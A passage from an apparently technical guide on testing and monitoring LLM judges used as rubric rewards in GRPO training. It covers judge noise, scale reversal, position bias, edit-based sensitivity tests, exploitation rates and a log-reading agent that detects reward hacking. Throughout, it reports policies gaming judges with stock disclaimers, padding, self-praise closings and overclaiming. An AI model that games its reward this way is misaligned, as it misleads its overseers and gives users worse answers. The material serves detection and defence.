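A score cap does have a predictable effect on the training signal. In the earlier saffron tea example, answers A and B both met all eight items, although B contained an invented success rate, and C and D met six. Adding a ninth item of equal weight for "contains no invented figures" gives scores of 9, 8, 7 and 7. B's advantage is then +0.30, so the update still reinforces B. If the developer instead caps the eight-item total at 4 for any answer containing an invented figure, the scores are 8, 4, 6 and 6, and B's advantage is −1.41.

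In the same group, however, the cap also moves C and D to exactly the average score, so the update no longer discourages D for leaving out its safety warnings. If the judge wrongly decides that a good answer invented a figure, the cap would halve that answer's score, whereas the same mistake on the ninth item would lower it by one point. Caps therefore suit serious faults that the judge can detect reliably.

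## Testing the judge before training

Once developers have chosen a scale and criteria, they can find many of a judge's faults before training. The tests need a few hundred answers and some extra calls to the judge. The answers should come from the policy, in the same group size as in training, because GRPO compares answers only within a group.

The developer should start by running the judge twice on the same responses with the same prompt and counting how many scores change. If a fifth of them change, about as many will probably change after a harmless rewording of the scale, and without the repeat run the developer would mistakenly attribute those changes to the rewording.

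### The judge's noise and the spread between answers

To measure the noise, the developer scores every answer several times with the same prompt and settings as in training. This is worth doing even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges at temperature 0 on five benchmarks. Between 64% and 98% of answers got the same score twice, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

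Suppose each answer gets $m$ scores. Let $V_{\text{noise}}$ be the variance of an answer's scores around their own mean, averaged over all answers. Let $V_{\text{means}}$ be the variance of the answers' mean scores within a group, averaged over all groups. Noise pushes those means apart too, so the developer subtracts its contribution to get the stable spread between answers:

$$V_{\text{spread}} = V_{\text{means}} - \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{m}$$

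The share of the variation in a single score that comes from stable differences between answers is then

$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{spread}}}{V_{\text{spread}}+V_{\text{noise}}}$$

Suppose a judge scores four answers twice each, giving 5 and 4, 4 and 4, 4 and 5, and 3 and 3. The variances of the pairs are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, so $V_{\text{noise}}$ is their average, 0.25. The means of the pairs are 4.5, 4, 4.5 and 3, and their variance is 0.5. Half of $V_{\text{noise}}$ remains in that variance because each mean averages two scores, so the spread is $0.5 - 0.125 = 0.375$. Then $\rho$ is $0.375/0.625 = 0.6$, and the other 40% of the variation is chance. A real estimate needs many groups, because chance can make the estimated spread negative in a single group.

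*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models built for legal, tax and journalistic work, compares noise with spread in this way when screening rewards.

A low $\rho$ mostly wastes training. When a group's answers don't really differ, dividing by the standard deviation turns the judge's noise into full-sized advantages. But pure noise isn't tied to any particular kind of answer, so its effects tend to cancel over many prompts. Averaging $k$ independent scores per answer divides the noise variance by $k$. In the example, averaging two scores would raise the stable share from 0.6 to 0.75, and averaging four would raise it to 0.86, but these would take two and four times as many judge calls.

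A high $\rho$ is less informative, because a judge that reliably adds a point for a disclaimer also has a large, stable spread in its scores. The developer also needs to check the spread separately, because a judge that gives every answer a 5 has no noise, but the policy can learn nothing from it.

### Reversing the scale

A judge that follows the words on a scale should reach the same verdict whether "excellent" is printed next to 5 or next to 1. Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing the numbers and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, character for character. On a 5-point scale, they converted each reversed score $s^{\text{rev}}$ back with

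$$\tilde{s} = 6 - s^{\text{rev}}$$

On a 10-point scale the constant is 11. They then counted how often the converted score matched the original one exactly, and subtracted this from how often the judge matched itself on a plain repeat:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

The result is called the reversal deficit. A deficit near zero means that reversing the judge's scale affects its judgments no more than asking again does.

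The subtraction can change which judge looks better. The judges rated the 1,600 summaries in the SummEval benchmark for coherence, consistency and relevance.

| Judge | Agreement on repeat | Agreement after reversal | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.25 |

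After the scale is reversed, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B have similar agreement, at 0.819 and 0.808, but reversal affects Gemma much more. Gemma's scores are almost perfectly repeatable when the scale stays the same, so its agreement drops by $0.977 - 0.808 = 0.169$. GPT-5.4 is less consistent even on an unchanged scale, and its agreement drops by only about 0.04. GPT-OSS-120B has much lower agreement after reversal than Gemma, but its drop is less than half as large.

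GPT-4o-mini did worst on this benchmark and on two of the others. It was also the training judge in *Rubrics as Rewards* and one of the two training judges in *Judging the Judges*.

Of the 35 pairs of seven judges and five benchmarks, 34 had a positive deficit and one had a deficit of zero. Thirty deficits were above 0.02, the size Kim and colleagues treat as large enough to matter, and 25 of those had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a larger deficit than the 27-billion one on four of the five benchmarks.

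The largest deficit was Gemma's 0.333 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored from 1 to 10. Exact matches are harder on a longer scale, so that figure isn't comparable with those from 5-point benchmarks. But Gemma also had the highest agreement after reversal among the judges on MT-Bench, which shows how misleading raw agreement can be.

The type of criterion seems to matter as well. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which asks whether the source article supports the summary's claims, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on the numbers when they can check a criterion against a text. If so, this would be another reason to write the settled facts into a criterion. But safety was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark even though its criteria were fairly explicit, and nobody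 has tested the idea by rewriting the same criteria both ways.

Judgments on a reversed scale may also be noisier. When Kim and colleagues repeated both versions with GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval, its judgments matched 90.2% of the time on the normal scale, 86.6% on the reversed scale, and 65.0% across the two. Using the average of the two repeat figures as the baseline, instead of the normal-scale figure alone, lowers the deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points. The correction is small here but could be larger for a judge that is much less consistent on the reversed scale, so it is safer to repeat both versions.

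Exact agreement is a rather crude measure for a training reward. If reversal changes a group's scores from 5, 4, 4 and 3 to 4, 3, 3 and 2, no score matches, yet the policy would learn the same thing because a uniform shift cancels within the group. If the scores change to 5, 5, 4 and 3, three of the four match, but the second answer now ties with the first. The developer should also check how often reversal changes the order of two answers in the same group, and again compare that rate with the rate for a plain repeat.

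Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison between the systems that wrote the answers. On MT-Bench, Gemma ranked the systems as consistently across the two scale directions as across two plain runs, despite its deficit of 0.333. But those rankings average over many answers, so individual groups could still be reordered.

### Averaging the two directions

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to score each answer in both directions and average the results:

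$$\bar{s} = \frac{s + (6-s^{\text{rev}})}{2}$$

Suppose a judge using a 1-to-5 scale tends to write numbers half a point too high. An answer that deserves a 4 gets 4.5 on average on the normal scale. On the reversed scale it deserves a 2 but gets 2.5, which converts back to 3.5. The two scores average 4, so the error disappears. An answer that deserves a 5 still gets 5 on the normal scale, because the scale stops there, but gets 4.5 after conversion from the reversed scale, for an average of 4.75. The errors cancel only if they are equally large and have opposite signs after conversion, which is least likely at the ends of the scale.

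On the two benchmarks with human ratings, averaging brought the scores closer to those ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, and nine of the improvements were clearly distinguishable from zero. On the three benchmarks where a judge picks the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in two.

However, the average uses two judge calls and the comparison used one, and averaging any two scores would remove some noise. Kim and colleagues checked this with four open-weight judges by comparing the mixed average with the average of two normal passes and with that of two reversed passes. The mixed average did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. With Gemma on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, it was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal passes but only 0.19 points more accurate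 than two reversed ones. The reversed scale apparently just worked better for that judge on that task.

A developer who can make two judge calls per answer can reasonably use one for each direction of the scale and average the scores, which avoids having to guess the better direction. The average also allows half points, which break some ties, and GRPO can use them if the half points reflect quality. With only one call per answer, it makes more sense to test both directions against human ratings and keep the better one. These results are only about judges, since Kim and colleagues did not train a policy with either scale or with the average.

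### Changing the order and the labels

The same approach works for other features of the prompt that shouldn't affect the score. The developer changes one feature, has the judge score the same answers again, and compares how many scores change with how many change when the prompt stays the same.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) started with a prompt that lists the score descriptions from 1 to 5. They then reversed the order, shuffled it, or replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. In another version, they added a reference answer with a stated score of 5. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with a rubric for each task.

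| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |

These percentages include the judges' ordinary noise. If a judge matches itself on 85% of repeats, 15% of its scores would differ even if the change had no effect, so GPT-4o's 16.5% for Roman numerals might be mostly noise. Qwen3-8B's 46.2% is harder to attribute to noise. Most changes were small. GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.29 points when the list ran from 5 to 1, or about 1.2 points for each score that changed.

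A reference answer gives the judge new information and may well correct its scores, so the last column isn't evidence of bias in the same sense. But a developer who adds one can't assume that old and new scores are comparable. Li and colleagues became interested in the problem while evaluating a financial assistant, after adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

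To separate a liking for a position from a liking for a score, every score has to appear in every position. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat a list of score descriptions as a multiple-choice question. They rotate the list through its five starting points, both forwards and backwards, which gives ten orders with each score in each position twice. If $p_j$ is the share of verdicts that fall on position $j$ of $n$, the strength of the bias is

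$$V = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(p_j-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2}$$

This measure, Cramér's $V$, is 0 when the judge picks every position equally often and 1 when it always picks the same one.

The direction of position bias varied across the six judges tested. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B picked the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to the neutral 20% for both. On a scale listed from 1 to 5, Gemma's bias toward the last option would produce extra 5s, and so more ties at the top of the scale, where telling answers apart matters most for training the policy. Listing the options from 5 to 1 would have the opposite effect.

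The bias also depends on the number of options. Gemma-3-27B's $V$ was 0.17 with two options, 0.07 with three, 0.11 with five and 0.22 with nine, and most of the other judges were also least biased with three or five. A developer who moves to a finer scale to reduce ties should repeat this test, since some of the new score differences may come from the layout of the list.

When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of the criteria used to judge summaries and short stories, and found a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80. Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes this effect but requires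 more calls.

### How much a change of order matters

These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues took prompts with four candidate answers and compared the top answer under the usual order with the top answer under the average of all ten orders. The two differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall position bias, had a different winner on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these differences are probably broken ties, since repeating one order gives mostly whole-number scores and averaging over ten orders gives fractions. A changed winner therefore doesn't always mean the usual order picked a worse answer.

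A developer doesn't need all ten orders to reduce the problem. Three rotated orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that all ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The improvement was clear in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias.

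Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options was less useful and left the average bias almost unchanged. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. But the financial assistant case suggests that scored examples also change scores in other ways, so a developer who adds them should rerun the earlier tests.

Xu and colleagues did not train policies on these scores. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group, so a developer who randomises the order during training should probably use the same orders for every answer in a group. Any shift that an order causes in all the scores then cancels. If each answer gets its own random order, the shift differs between answers and adds noise to the comparison.

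### Editing the answer instead of the prompt

The tests so far change the judge's instructions and keep the answer fixed. The developer can also keep the instructions fixed and edit the answer. Some edits leave the construct unchanged, such as turning a paragraph into a list. Others change the construct and as little else as possible, such as deleting the word "may" from a claim that the evidence only partly supports.

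Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn these into two numbers. Write $J(x)$ for the judge's verdict on an answer $x$ and $Tx$ for the edited answer. Then

$$S = \Pr\left[J(x)=J(Tx)\right] \text{ when } T \text{ preserves the construct}$$

$$R = \Pr\left[J(x)\neq J(Tx)\right] \text{ when } T \text{ changes it}$$

$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ is its construct sensitivity. A judge that gives every answer a 3 out of 5 has $S=1$ and $R=0$, because no edit ever changes its verdict. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has $S=0$ and $R=1$. Both judges are useless, but $S$ and $R$ average 0.5 for each, so the two numbers have to be kept separate. Most tests of judges, including all the tests of scales and lists above, measure only some kind of invariance. The judge that always gives a 3 would pass them, even the scale reversal, because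 a reversed 3 converts back to a 3.

Chen and colleagues applied the pair to one construct, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits broadened a claim, for example by changing "this basin" to "all basins". Others made it more confident by removing a hedge, dropping a stated condition or adding a word like "substantially". The edits meant to preserve the construct changed the format, register or clause order.

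One language model wrote the edits and another checked them, but three people decided whether each edit made the sentence claim more. They judged 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to change the claim, but only 96 of the 190 that were meant to leave it unchanged.

The seven judges gave graded scores, which Chen and colleagues converted into verdicts using cutoffs chosen so that every judge's verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. With these cutoffs, average invariance was 0.945 and average construct sensitivity was 0.319, meaning the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that the human readers had confirmed. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an $R$ of 0.561, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, had 0.093.

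| Edit | Share of changes the judges noticed |
|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | 21.0% |

The bottom row is the worrying one for a developer who wants to reward honesty about uncertainty, because an answer gains little by keeping a warranted "may" if the judge rarely detects its removal. All seven judges were more sensitive to what a claim covers than to how confidently it is stated, although for one the gap was only 0.003. The study used scientific sentences, so a judge could do better or worse on medical advice.

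The 0.319 may also understate what a training reward would detect, because a verdict changes only when the score crosses the cutoff, while GRPO can use any drop in the score. But $R$ counts changes in either direction, and a judge that scores an answer higher after its hedge is removed is worse than one whose score stays the same. A developer should therefore record the raw scores before and after each edit and compare how often they fall with how often they rise.

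The invariance figure doesn't cover length. Chen and colleagues had planned to test padding and added detail, but their readers couldn't agree on whether those edits left the claim unchanged. Part of the trouble was that the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. The readers judged that 67% of the 46 such edits in the first batch had changed the claim. After a program filtered those phrases out, the share fell to 11%, but one reader still thought that adding detail changes a claim. An $S$ of 0.945 therefore doesn't mean that these judges ignore length, which policies in several of the earlier experiments learned to exploit.

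The abstract says that pressure to be accurate affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but the body of the paper lists this as an untested prediction.

### A set of edits for the medical assistant

The developer of the medical assistant could build a small test of this kind from ordinary answers.

| Edit | What the score should do | What the policy could learn otherwise |
|---|---|---|
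| Turn the paragraphs into a bulleted list | Stay the same | To use lists everywhere |
| Add the stock disclaimer to the answer about antibiotics | Fall, or at least not rise | To add it to every answer |
| Delete "the trials were small" from the answer about a herbal remedy | Fall | That specific doubt earns nothing |
| Change "may help some people" to "helps most people" in the same answer | Fall | That overclaiming is free |

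The anchor "explicitly acknowledges uncertainty" would fail on the second row, no matter how carefully the judge applied it. The test can reveal this only because the developer derived the expected results from the construct. If they had come from the anchor's wording, the disclaimer would have counted as a real improvement and the reward would have passed.

Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the quality being scored. Making an answer more formal shouldn't affect its accuracy score, but it should affect its tone score. The developer therefore needs people to confirm the expected result of each edit, as Chen and colleagues did, especially for edits that add text.

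### Reversed, deleted and padded answers

Larger edits can test a whole rubric at once. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers from HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences, or adding irrelevant ones. They damaged more and more of the sentences to measure how steeply the score fell.

Reversed sentences lowered the scores sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. The score often didn't drop by a quarter until more than 35% of the sentences had been changed. The benchmarks come with their own criteria, so this small effect could be due to the judge, to criteria that don't mention irrelevant text, or to both.

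The second explanation fits HealthBench's heavy weighting of presence-based criteria, since adding an off-topic paragraph can't make an answer fail them. *RubricRobustness* used deliberately off-topic filler, which is easy to recognise. A policy's padding is more likely to be loosely relevant, and a rubric that doesn't penalise obvious filler is unlikely to penalise that.

A developer can run the same test on a training rubric by adding one, two and four irrelevant sentences to the same answer and plotting the score. A flat line means that the judge doesn't penalize the extra text. A rising line is worse, because training then rewards the policy for writing more, whether or not the text is useful. Reversing the meaning of a sentence is a useful check that the judge's score depends on the answer's content at all, but a judge that passes may still fail to detect a missing hedge, which is a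 much less obvious fault than a false statement.

### From a weakness in the judge to a habit in the policy

A judge that fails a test is open to reward hacking, but the policy may not learn to exploit it during training. In two of the eight planted-bias settings described earlier, the policy never exploited the judge's bonus, possibly because its answers rarely contained the rewarded feature. A developer can roughly estimate the risk of reward hacking before training by counting how often the untrained policy's answers contain the feature the test exposed.

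Some of a judge's weaknesses carry over to the policy it is used to train. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained policies on the same questions and rubrics with different judges. The Claude Sonnet judge gave higher rewards to longer answers, and more of the resulting policy's answers reached the maximum length. The Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters was slightly less likely to give every answer in a group the same reward. Policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge were about as good as those trained with the two larger judges, so developers still need to test a judge even if they choose the most capable model.

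A judge can also do well on a fixed set of answers but poorly in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was very accurate on a fixed test set. After 800 training steps, the judge gave nearly the same score to every answer within each of the eight four-answer groups the researchers checked from its run. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge of the same type varied its scores more and trained the best policy in the comparison, according to GPT-4o's grades on 100 held-out science prompts.

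Eight groups are a small sample, and the judge's scores may have become uniform only because the policy had learned to write answers the judge scores highly. In that case, no test on the starting policy's answers would have revealed the problem. Adding some answers from a stronger model to the test set shows early how the judge scores better answers, though after hundreds of training steps against the judge, the policy may write answers unlike any in the set.

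For the same reason, a developer who has narrowed the choice to two or three judges will learn more from a short training run with each than from more tests on fixed answers. The comparison of small judges also recommends choosing a judge by the quality of the policy it trains, not just by its accuracy on a fixed set.

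## Monitoring the training run

Even if a judge passes its tests before training, the developer has to keep checking the reward during the run, and can't detect a problem from the training reward alone. In the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, which used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). But a panel of stronger judges found that in the two runs with the weak judge, the answers had stopped improving about halfway through.

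### What to record at each checkpoint

At each checkpoint, the policy should answer the same few hundred held-out prompts with the same sampling settings. The developer then records five things:

- the training reward, from the training judge
- a reference evaluation, from judges that play no part in training
- the length of the answers
- the number of factual claims and the share that are false, which another language model can estimate
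- how often stock phrases appear, such as the medical assistant's disclaimer

The combination of these measurements is more informative than any one of them.

| What the logs show | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward and reference evaluation rise together | The answers meet more of the rubric | Whether length and false claims are rising too |
| Training reward rises while the reference evaluation stalls | The policy is exploiting the judge's errors | Which criteria only the training judge credits |
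| Both rise, along with length and false claims | The rubric rewards extra content but barely penalises errors | Ratings from judges that don't have the rubric |
| One phrase spreads quickly among high-scoring answers | The judge or the rubric rewards the phrase | Whether it appears where it makes no sense |

Length by itself is a poor warning sign. Answers grew most with the weak judge, by a factor of 4.1 in medicine, but they also grew with the strong judge, and the policies trained with that judge kept improving on the reference evaluation. Growth in length is more suspicious once scores on the reference evaluation have stopped rising.

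The developer should count disclaimers separately on questions with settled answers and on questions the evidence leaves open. If disclaimers become equally common on both, the policy is learning to add them whether or not the answer is in doubt, but if they increase only on the open questions, it may be learning when doubt is warranted. The developer can also find phrases nobody thought to search for by comparing early and late answers and listing the wording that has become much more common.

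A reference evaluation needs relatively few judge calls. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts per subject, three judges and a checkpoint every 25 training steps. Each call covers a whole rubric, so a checkpoint takes 900 calls and a run takes about 18,000. Training the medical policy took about a million calls to the training judge. The evaluation adds less than 2% to that number, although each call to a frontier model costs more.

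### How much of the new credit is wrong

The gap between the training reward and the reference reward shows how much unearned credit has built up. To see what the policy is learning now, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge credits at this checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all the reference judges reject:

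$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $J_{i,k}$ is 1 if every reference judge rejects the criterion and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the rubric for the saffron tea question has these five criteria, with made-up verdicts from a training judge and three reference judges.

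| Criterion | Weight | Credited at last checkpoint | Credited now | Reference judges who agree now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the tea is not enough as a standalone treatment | 8 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Discusses the trials and their uncertainty | 7 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Warns about interactions with other medicines | 6 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Says when to seek urgent help | 5 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
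| Explains what a typical dose is | 4 | No | No | 0 of 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of $8+7+5=20$. The credit about the trials is the only new one that all three reference judges reject, so the rate is $7/20$, or 35%. The credit for the interaction warning is also wrong, but it is left out because it isn't new. The urgent-help criterion doesn't count as exploited because one reference judge accepts it. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be $12/20$, or 60%, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds.

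| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, even though the larger policies earned higher reference rewards.

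Part of the rise may come from chance rather than from learning new shortcuts. Even a policy that has stopped changing will earn some new credits, because its answers and the judge's verdicts both vary. As real improvements become rarer, these chance credits make up more of the total, and they probably involve borderline criteria on which the judge is often wrong. A developer can measure this effect by sampling two sets of answers from the same checkpoint and calculating the rate between them. But chance credits alone wouldn't explain why the training reward kept rising after the reference reward had stalled.

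The rates under the strong judge also need some caution, because some of the credits counted as exploited may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B just over 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did.

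The comparison with experts used different rubrics and answers from older GPT-4 models, so it is only a rough guide to accuracy during training. Still, a difference of about four to six points on fixed answers accompanied exploitation rates about three times as high by the end of training, so a judge that looks only slightly worse in advance can be much worse for training.

### The decline on HealthBench

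HealthBench provides a check that doesn't depend on the panel or the training rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical checkpoints on 1,000 of its prompts, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They report that it lost 25% of its gain, but their scores give a loss of about 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

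The decline supports the panel's finding that the weak judge's later rewards did not reflect better answers. The weak-judge policy still scored well above the untrained model at step 450, so testing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the better policy from step 200.

### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues analysed all 53,447 incorrect new credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model sorted the sentences into three kinds. The examples below are made up.

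| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a risk and what to do about it, but the answer gives only the risk |
| Treating something unstated as if it were there | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that the trials were small, but the answer says only that research continues |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks about interactions with antidepressants, but the answer mentions medicines in general |

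The most common specific error was overlooking one of the parts a criterion required (32.9% of all cases). Another 21.1% involved accepting an answer because it was on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors reflect general difficulties in checking rubrics. The mix could also reflect these particular rubrics, since both judges applied the same compound criteria. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to explain why the judge had been fooled, so it would have found an error even when the judge was right.

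Because the mix of error types is stable, the number of errors is a better warning sign than a change in their type. A developer with little time can also check a sample of new credits for the usual errors, which are missing parts, unstated content and answers that merely stay on topic.

### The self-internalization gap

A policy can often write answers that meet the rubric much better than its usual ones do. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained medical model's instructions, the reference panel gave its answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The self-internalization gap measures how close the policy has come to writing the rubric-guided answers without seeing the rubric.

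At each checkpoint, the policy writes 10 answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The policy then processes each of these answers again, with and without the rubric, to calculate how likely it would have been to write that answer in each case. The gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average over answers } o \text{ of } \left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\right]$$

Here $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability per token when the policy has the rubric, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the average when it doesn't. A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative because the rubric makes the answers more likely.

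Measuring how much the rubric changes an answer's average log-probability per token doesn't require a judge. If the average is −0.60 with the rubric and −0.90 without it, the gap is −0.30, which means that each token is typically about 26% less likely without the rubric. If training narrows the gap to −0.10, each token is typically about 10% less likely. A gap near zero means that the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it writes when following the rubric.

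Within each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference reward. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both quantities improve early in training and two curves that rise together will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because in every run the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the highest reference reward. This happened midway through training under the weak judges, after which the gap levelled off or widened, while under the strong judges the gap kept narrowing until the final checkpoint.

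Choosing checkpoints by the gap also worked for the larger medical policies trained with the weak judge. It led to the checkpoint with the highest reference reward for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and to one 75 steps before the best for the 32-billion-parameter policy. The checkpoints chosen this way were at most 0.13 percentage points below the highest reference reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for those chosen by the training reward.

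The gap may widen because false credits pull the policy away from what the rubric requires. If the judge credits any mention of "studies", the policy can learn to mention them without discussing what they found. Its ordinary answers then become less likely to discuss the trials properly, even though the policy would do so if it had the rubric.

The gap could also narrow because the rubric-guided answers have got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out in both weak-judge runs by having the panel grade those answers throughout training. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. A developer using the gap should repeat this check from time to time.

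The gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because it only measures how closely the model's behaviour follows the rubric. When the medical assistant is given the anchor "explicitly acknowledges uncertainty", it may well respond with the stock disclaimer. As training teaches it to add the disclaimer without the anchor, the gap narrows and the run appears to be going well. Similarly, in the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the final one. The gap may also miss habits that appear both with and without the rubric, such as closing every answer with self-praise, because the two probabilities would rise together.

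### An agent that reads the training logs

A developer can have an agent read the training logs to find shortcuts that nobody knows about in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes one such agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), and tests of it on CHERRL's planted-bias runs. The agent is a language model with tools for reading answers, calculating statistics, running Python code and tracking hypotheses. It can access the training step, the prompt, the answer, the total score and the rubric, but not the clean reward, the planted bonus or the estimated onset.

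The agent first compares answers from the beginning, middle and end of the run. When it finds a possible shortcut, it measures how common it is at steps in between, then looks more closely at the period when it spread. In one successful case, the agent noticed that answers had begun to end with phrases containing "feel free". It traced their spread and found that it began at step 91, which matched the researchers' estimate.

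The researchers ran the agent with two underlying models on the six runs in which hacking occurred. The table compares the agent's onset estimates with the researchers' own onsets and ranges.

| Run | Onset (range) | Agent with Qwen3.5-plus | Agent with Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 83 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 76 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 157 |
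| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 385 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 459 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 489 |

With Qwen3.5-plus, the agent's errors totalled 120 steps, 82 of them on the gradual format shortcut. Only two estimates fell outside the ranges, by 5 and 6 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had errors totalling 198 steps with the same model, so the first agent's search procedure seems to have helped. A simpler monitor, which read three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 steps without seeing the scores, missed all three HealthBench cases. A friendly closing looks harmless in a single answer, and it is recognizable as a formula only when answers are compared across the run.

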